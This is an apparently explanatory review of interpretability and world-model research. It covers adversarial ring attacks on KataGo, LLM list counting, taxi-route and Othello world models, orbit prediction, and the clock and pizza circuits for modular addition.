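KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on larger groups (reported in Tseng, McLean et al., 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*). Such a rule might pass a count of empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. The total would be right for a branching chain, but in a ring the count could go round and include the same points again.

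Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the fault by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, one with the ring complete and one with a gap in it. KataGo's activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. This suggests where in the network to look for the fault, but doesn't show what rule the network uses.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings, at first 0.08%. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a new version that used a little search. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries:

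| Defence | Result against a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training against improving adversaries | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

All of these adversaries still used rings, in slightly different shapes that human players find about equally easy to handle. Another adversary beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits with a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

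The transformer also lost, so the weakness probably doesn't come from the design of convolutional networks, which might encourage local rules because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training, in which a program plays mostly against itself and may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake. They found that defending against any fixed adversary took little compute, so training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't settle whether today's Go programs have the same weakness.

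### Counting cities and counting chemicals

Another way to test whether a network has learned an algorithm is to change what a problem is about while keeping the procedure the same. Column addition, for example, works equally well on prices and distances. When researchers changed the details of school mathematics problems in earlier tests of this kind, language models' scores varied considerably, but those problems also required knowledge and several steps of reasoning.

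Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, chose a simpler task, counting the items in a list. The items were addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. Each list contained one kind of item, with no duplicates and a vertical bar between items, and the lengths ran from 7 to about 650. Every model got 80 lists of each kind. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the kind of item a model counted best and the kind it counted worst, in percentage points:

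| Model | Gap | Gap with a marker around every item |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 | 8 |

Even if a model counted all six kinds equally well, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to about 14 points between the best and worst kinds, with 80 lists of each. The gaps for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are clearly larger, but those for the other two models may be mostly noise.

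It is less clear that the meaning of the items causes the gap. Chemical names are about 41 tokens long, and city names about 3. Ríos-García and colleagues repeated the test with lists of equal token length, and gaps of more than 25 points remained. But a list of cities then contains roughly ten times as many items as a list of chemicals, which makes it harder to count regardless of what the items mean. Neither comparison holds both the number of items and their length constant.

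The researchers also shuffled the tokens within each item, which destroys most of the meaning. Shuffling changed the scores, but it made no big difference when the prompt named the separator. They accept that this points to the statistics of the tokens rather than their meaning. Even so, neither should affect a procedure that counts separators.

The wrong answers are better evidence of a heuristic. In early trials, more than half of every model's wrong answers were multiples of 10. If the models had counted one by one and occasionally slipped, only about a tenth of their wrong answers would have been multiples of 10. They seem to have estimated instead, as a person might when faced with 600 items.

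A person told to take more care can count properly, so the researchers tested whether the models could too. When they raised o3's reasoning effort, its accuracy hardly changed and its gap tended to grow. They also gave three of the models a tool for running Python, which can count a list exactly. Both accuracy and the gap increased, presumably because the models didn't always use the tool or made mistakes copying the list into it.

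Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models approximate algorithms rather than implement them. That is a reasonable reading of the results for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 on this task, but it goes too far as a claim about all language models and all procedures. The test covers one task and four models, all released in 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Do current models go beyond shallow heuristics?

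In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald reply to critics who regard current language models as mere collectors of word statistics. They agree that earlier networks often used heuristics that led to wrong answers, but say that today's models, at least in their use of language, "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics".

In a 2018 study, recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order, whereas English requires one based on sentence structure. In 2025, other researchers used the same training data with a different training objective, and their models learned the structural rule. So the training data did not make the earlier failure unavoidable.

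Futrell and Mahowald give more weight to evidence from probes and interventions, which have revealed representations of sentence structure that models use to produce their output and that carry over between languages. This evidence doesn't depend on a tester having thought of the right heuristic, but it doesn't rule out that the same models use heuristics elsewhere. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models sometimes analyse a sentence wrongly and don't always generalise as people do, so their claim is compatible with poor results on counting.

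Futrell and Mahowald also object to tests that many people would fail. In one, the model has to pretend that "glart" means both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, and then say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. They write that even they aren't sure how to answer. A model may also use a different system to answer questions about grammar than it uses to write ordinary sentences, in which case failing this test would reveal little about its command of English.

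When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 the question, it gave the answer the critics had intended and pointed out an assumption that could change it. They don't generally recommend judging models by single prompts, and this applies to successes too, because one right answer about "glart" rules out few of the ways the model could have reached it.

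## Networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits

Nobody has a complete description of English, so researchers can't check a language model against one. They can instead build a small world whose structure they know exactly, train a network only on sequences from that world, and test whether it has recovered the structure. They hope to find a world model, meaning that the network internally represents the state of whatever produced the data and uses that representation to produce its outputs. For a network that gives driving directions, the state includes the car's current position, which does not appear in the directions.

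### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The training data did not include the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and the networks learned to predict the next direction.

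Of the three training datasets, one used the shortest route between two points, another varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third used random walks. The networks appeared to perform very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of points were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. The turn each network ranked first was legal nearly 100% of the time.

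Legal turns are weak evidence that a network has learned a map, though. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where the players keep dropping discs until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random without seeing the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. The taxi's world is a finite automaton whose state is the current intersection together with the destination. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, any two different states also have some continuation that is legal from one and not from the other. This suggests two tests, in which a network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%:

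- **Compression.** Take two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. Generate 30 continuations after one route and check that the network also accepts them after the other. A single rejection makes the score for that pair 0.
- **Distinction.** Take two routes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that really separate the two states that the network also treats as separating them. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are real.

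| Training data | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. If a network had a 2.3% chance of wrongly rejecting each continuation, independently of the others, it would accept all 30 only about half the time (0.977^30 ≈ 0.50). The random-walk network's score of 0.50 could therefore result from fairly rare mistakes, but the other two networks did much worse.

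The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program invented a street only when no real one fitted the route. The random-walk network's map contained streets that would have to pass over other streets, and some labelled northwest that ran east. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random slips don't explain the network's errors well.

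In the final test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if a street were closed. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Shortest-path routes in the training data average a little under 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects about a third of them. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The random-walk network performed well until detours replaced most of its turns, so MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* overstates the problem when it reports that detours made all the navigation networks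 fail.

Random data also worked better for the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on random legal games scored 0.98. In MIT's account, Vafa suggests that random games expose a network to the full range of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would never make.

Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to language models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored 0.21 on compression, because it often judged the same new statement differently after two equivalent sets of clues.

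### The map inside the taxi network

All of these tests use only the network's outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection to get one direction in activation space per intersection. From these directions they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Probes also correctly predicted which intersection a legal move would lead to for 89% of moves from intersections they had not trained on.

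To check that the network uses this map, they picked pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the network's activity and added the other's. The network then chose the correct move for the other intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used random intersections.

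The network makes mistakes because its internal record of the current position is sometimes wrong. It represents thousands of intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. On a long ride with the destination still far away, which is very rare in the training data, the signal for the current position gets weaker. The signal for a different intersection can then become the strongest, and the network may output a turn that is legal only there. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Compression improved only partially, so this may not be the whole explanation.

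They also found that the compression test can be misleading. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network's activity after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection, even though 94 of those pairs failed the test. The network made its mistakes later, while following the continuations. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network has failed to represent two routes as leading to the same place.

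In the two networks trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Both networks had a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination that affects which turn they choose. Heading roughly towards the destination is a good heuristic on ordinary routes, but a driver who knows little else will get lost after a detour. The original verdict seems about right for these two networks, although it was wrong about the map inside the random-walk network.

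Training a network to predict more than the next turn might also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the network to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training in networks of the same size. Probes for streets improved from 82% to 95%, but compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from training networks to predict several turns at once.

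### The inductive bias probe

A network might have a world model and still not apply it to new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed testing how a trained network learns a new task. When several functions fit the data, every learner tends towards some of them, and this tendency is its inductive bias. If a network has learned that a taxi's position matters, it should need only a few examples to learn a new function of position.

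Their "inductive bias probe" doesn't read a quantity from the network's activations, unlike the probes in earlier sections. For a world with a finite number of states, it works like this:

1. Assign 0 or 1 to every state at random.
2. Make a dataset of 100 input sequences, labelling each with the number for the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, which means training it a little further on the new task.
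4. Record the copy's predictions for sequences outside the dataset.
5. Do this for 100 datasets and compare the predictions.

If m_D(x) is the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the two scores are

R-IB = Pr[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] for x and x′ in the same state,

D-IB = Pr[m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′)] for x and x′ in different states.

R-IB measures whether the learner respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them.

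For example, suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line with three positions and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay (S). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and RSR both end at position 3. There are four ways to label these two positions. The table shows what two imaginary learners might predict for R, RRL, RR and RSR, in that order. One uses the position, and the other uses only the last move.

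| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Uses position | Uses last move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Each row has two pairs of sequences in the same state, for a total of eight comparisons. The learner that uses position gives matching predictions in all eight, so its R-IB is 1. The last-move learner does so in six, so its R-IB is 0.75. There are also 16 comparisons between different states. The predictions differ in eight of these for the first learner and four for the second, so their D-IB scores are 0.5 and 0.25. Even a perfect learner can't score above 0.5 here, because two states get the same random label half the time. A learner that always predicted 0 would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, which is why the test needs both scores.

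Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested networks on a line with five positions and on Othello. After the networks were trained on moves, their top choices were legal every time on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello. For comparison, they fine-tuned networks that started from random parameters.

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
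|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The trained transformer does poorly even on the line, and in Othello it scores no better than a transformer that was not trained on any games. But its training on games did teach it something useful about the board that these scores don't measure. When the researchers then trained both transformers to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the one already trained on games reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%.

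The transformer trained on Othello may have learned something closer to the set of legal moves than to the board itself. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and all the networks were worse at distinguishing such boards than boards with different legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the rest. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

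The taxi network also tends to represent intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues found that, as a result, when the network mistakes one intersection for another, the error is usually harmless, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the right one too. The grouping therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a map. In one training run they studied, the network learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell intersections apart.

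### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

The most striking results from the inductive bias probe concern planets. In the early 1600s, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained these paths by a force between two bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to falling apples and tides.

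Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences from solar systems with up to ten planets and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

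In Newton's theory, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets of simple functions of this state. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted both the size and direction of the forces poorly. A simple method given the true state did well with the same amount of data, so there were enough examples to solve the problem.

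For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems. They gave its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a short formula that fits. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program found the correct law all five times when it was given the simple method's predictions instead.

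The five formulas are good evidence that the fine-tuned network's predictions don't follow one law of gravity, but much weaker evidence that the network contains five laws. A program that has to return a formula will find one even for disorderly predictions, and may easily find a different one for a new sample. Vafa and colleagues are fairly careful about this, writing that the network extrapolates "as if" it constructs a different law for each sample.

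In a small test, they also gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's path and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor.

### How design choices produced Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. Each token starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10.

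Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in these lists of numbers that matched the true coordinates. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If they are evenly spread, the typical error is about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. The network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have had more precise information in some other form, but distances would be hard to calculate from coordinates this imprecise.

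In smaller experiments on simple waves, the quality of the map approximately followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data reduces it by about 2.2. These gains slow down at larger scales.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network predicted from its own predictions, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

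The network now had an accurate map and made good predictions, but it still didn't represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues suspected that it could see too much of the past. A planet's next position r(t + Δt) is approximately

2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the star. Two past positions are therefore enough for someone who knows the force. With 100 positions, a network can also fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

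To find out which method each network used, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two sets of quantities. For Newton's method, these were the size of the force and its two components. For Kepler's, they were the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. The table shows the probes' approximate R² values.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
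|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, longer contexts made the force harder to read and the ellipse easier.

The contrast is clear, but each network still contains a lot of information about the other method's quantities. This is unsurprising because all the simulated stars had the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position, and two nearby positions are nearly enough to work out the whole ellipse. Probes also don't show whether a network uses the information they find. The context length supports the interpretation too, because a network that sees only two positions can't fit a curve to a long history. However, a network that sees 100 positions could combine several methods.

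Liu and colleagues also used a simpler world than Vafa and colleagues, with one planet per star and one time interval. Their results show that a general-purpose transformer can learn to represent gravitational force when its design favours this, but the same changes might not be enough in Vafa and colleagues' experiment.

### Is the ellipse only a heuristic?

Whether a procedure is an algorithm or a heuristic depends on the task. A single planet orbiting a fixed star follows an exact ellipse, and Kepler's laws give its speed along that path. A procedure that fits the ellipse correctly and continues along it is therefore an algorithm for predicting the planet's motion. If the task is to predict the motion of any objects under gravity, the same procedure is a heuristic, because it works approximately for planets that pull on each other slightly and fails when three similar stars orbit one another.

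The network with 100 positions also made better long-range predictions than the one with two. A curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Someone who compared the networks only on prediction accuracy would therefore prefer the one that represents forces less precisely.

A test like those in the previous section could separate the two methods by their answers. Suppose a rocket briefly pushes the planet into a new elliptical orbit. Two positions after the push are enough for Newton's method. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from the old and new orbits, and should make large errors until the old points drop out of its context. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would do better in situations unlike its training data.

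Kepler's method seems better described as a shallower understanding than as none. It reduces a long list of positions to a few meaningful numbers that can be used to predict new orbits accurately. But it doesn't explain why the orbit has that shape or what would happen if the star were heavier. If understanding comes in degrees, as Freeborn's account allows, a network could understand the shape of orbits well while barely understanding gravity.

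### Does failed transfer mean there is no world model?

Vafa and colleagues judged the orbit network by its behaviour after fine-tuning, which changes the network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and measured the network before and after. They tested the predicted forces on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution:

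| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the original network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Information about the force was therefore easy to read from the original network, but fine-tuning the whole network made the predictions almost useless. Internò and colleagues think the small dataset caused this, because every star in it had the same mass, whereas masses had varied in the original training. In the parts of the network that changed most, information about the planet's speed and distance became weaker, while information about mass remained.

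This seriously weakens the claim that the network had learned nothing like Newtonian mechanics, but it doesn't establish the opposite. The linear probe's predictions were off by about 25% on average, and a symbolic regression program fitted them with a formula that contained 1/r² and a leftover term, but not the product of the masses. The networks with 100 positions in Liu and colleagues' study also contained fairly good information about force, although they represented the ellipse more precisely.

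Success after fine-tuning can be just as misleading. Internò and colleagues also studied networks that were trained on simulated supernova explosions but predicted them badly. Linear probes found hardly any information about the total internal energy, with correlations of at most about 0.2. After full fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71, so the networks had probably learned about energy during fine-tuning.

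The inductive bias probe still measures something that matters in practice, because people often fine-tune networks on small datasets, and a network that loses its knowledge of physics in the process is of little use for new physics problems. But Vafa and colleagues' results don't show whether a network that fails the probe never had a world model, had one but didn't apply it to the new task, or had one that fine-tuning damaged.

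Changing the network's activity directly would be more informative, as it was for the taxi network. A researcher could alter the activity from which a probe reads the force, without any fine-tuning, and check whether the predicted orbit changes by the amount Newton's law requires. If the orbit didn't change, the network would contain information about the force but not use it, so the force would not be part of a world model as defined here.

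## Small networks read in full: addition on a clock face

By reading a network's parameters, researchers have come close to working out its complete procedure for modular addition. This task is much simpler than predicting orbits, for which nobody has worked out a network's complete procedure. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number called the modulus. Clocks have a modulus of 12, so a meeting that starts at 8 and lasts 6 hours ends at 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

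### Adding with angles

The numbers on a clock face are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. Because a full turn ends where it started, adding the angles gives the remainder without a separate division step.

A network computes a score for every possible answer and returns the answer with the highest score. One suitable score is the cosine of the angle between a candidate and the sum, which is 1 when they coincide and gets smaller as they move apart. In the example, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbors, 1 and 3, score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbors would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer.

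Adding more circles solves this. Suppose each number is 90° after the one before it on a second circle, and 150° on a third. The 12 numbers go round the second circle three times and the third five times, so these circles have frequencies 3 and 5, while the ordinary clock has frequency 1. The table shows the scores of candidates at different distances from the right answer.

| Steps from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Total |
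|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Only the right answer gets the top score on every circle. In general, if the modulus is P and the network uses frequencies k, the score of candidate c for the sum a + b is

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P).

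### A transformer that adds angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate token with no built-in order, like the binned coordinates in the orbit experiment. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

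The trained network uses circles with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It adds angles with two identities from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb),

where w = 2πk/113. The list of numbers for each token contains its cosines and sines. The attention heads and the MLP multiply and combine them, and the output layer turns the results into scores. If the five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 steps away, would score about 2.6.

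Nanda and colleagues looked for this procedure first in the weights, which they broke down into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the token lists, and later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix that turns MLP activations into scores consisted of cosines and sines at these five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over.

In the directions that the output layer uses, the activations also closely matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Most neurons worked at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

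Ablations then showed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss a lot, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When the researchers replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy stayed the same. The procedure explains 95% of the variance in the scores, and the rest seems to be mostly noise that slightly harms the network.

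### From stored answers to a circuit

The network got all its training examples right early on, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. This late change from memorising to answering unseen examples is called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

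Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final procedure, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier stages. They calculated the loss using only the five frequencies, which shows how well the new circuit works by itself. They also calculated the training loss without those frequencies, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. These measurements divide training into three phases:

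| Phase | Passes through the data | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network fits its training examples without the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The circuit grows and replaces memorised answers, but training and test loss hardly change |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The remaining memorised answers disappear and test loss falls sharply |

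The sudden jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual change. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters during training, probably caused this change. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger parameters than the circuit does, so once both fit the training data, weight decay pushes the network towards the circuit. The researchers' networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar pressure. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, with no delay.

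*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes a test of this explanation. If training favours whichever circuit is more efficient, the memorising one or the general one, then a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples, because a few answers can be stored efficiently. Researchers predicted this reversal, called "ungrokking", and then observed it.

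This is the clearest observed case of a network replacing stored answers with a general method. The researchers could test every possible input, describe the final circuit in detail, and follow its growth while the network's answers hardly changed. Beckmann and Queloz add that grokking usually shortens the description of a network, as we would expect if a rule replaces a list.

What the network learns first is less tidy than "stored answers" may suggest. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines grokking in a smaller network with a modulus of 23. In the memorising phase, its neurons already contained waves, but each neuron mixed many frequencies. The network also got a test pair right if the same pair had appeared in training in the opposite order. It is built to add the two inputs together before doing anything else, so this isn't evidence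 of insight into addition.

### The pizza procedure

Networks can learn modular addition without using the clock method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a modulus of 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both reached 100% accuracy. The standard transformer added angles, but the one with fixed attention used a procedure that nobody had described before.

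The new procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers on a clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4, though it is closer to the centre. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. So do 7 and 9, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

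This method has a weakness. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4 on the clock, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet. The same is true of 4 and 10, which add up to 2. The scores contain this weakness as an extra factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor shrinks to zero for opposite numbers. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

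Several circles make up for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When the researchers kept only one circle in the pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%. It was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. The clock network got every sum right with only three circles. When the researchers isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

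A network's design affects which procedure it learns. The clock procedure adds angles, which requires the multiplication that attention can provide, while the pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced the role of attention, the learned procedure switched fairly sharply from clock to pizza. Some networks seem to combine the two.

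Many networks fit neither description. Among one-layer transformers that added perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, compared with about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks placed the numbers along a line or on a twisted curve, and the researchers did not work out how these networks got their answers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That is fair for the most-studied small networks, but it may make the evidence look more uniform than it is.

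### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) think that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. Their paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number below 91. For example, several of these numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

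A circle can act like a remainder. In the earlier table, frequency 3 gives the top score to every candidate that is a multiple of four steps from the right answer, so it effectively identifies the answer's remainder after dividing by 4. With a prime modulus such as 113, no circle divides the numbers into exact groups like this. Each circle still gives high scores to an approximate group of candidates that are close together on it, and only the right answer scores highly on every circle. McCracken and colleagues found that this description fitted clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

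In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons for each circle as a group and compared hundreds of circuits statistically. They concluded that the two designs use equivalent representations and implement the same algorithm.

Part of this disagreement is about how much detail a description should include. Two programs can both use long division and still arrange the work differently. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can be very different at the level of individual computations. Anyone predicting the errors of a damaged or imperfect network would need those details, because a pizza network with one circle, unlike a clock network, fails on opposite numbers.

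### How crude neurons give an exact answer

These accounts describe what groups of neurons do together. He and colleagues worked out what each neuron contributes and how the contributions combine. They trained networks with 512 hidden neurons and a modulus of 23, and found that every neuron's parameters followed a wave with one frequency. The waves also had different starting points, or phases. If a neuron's input wave has phase φ, its output wave has phase 2φ, and its contribution to the score of candidate c is proportional to

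cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is highest at the right answer. The other two are noise, and the middle one is twice as strong as the useful term, so a single neuron adds very poorly. But the noise depends on φ and the useful term doesn't. If neurons of the same frequency have evenly spread phases, their noise adds up to zero, and three neurons with phases 120° apart would be enough for this.

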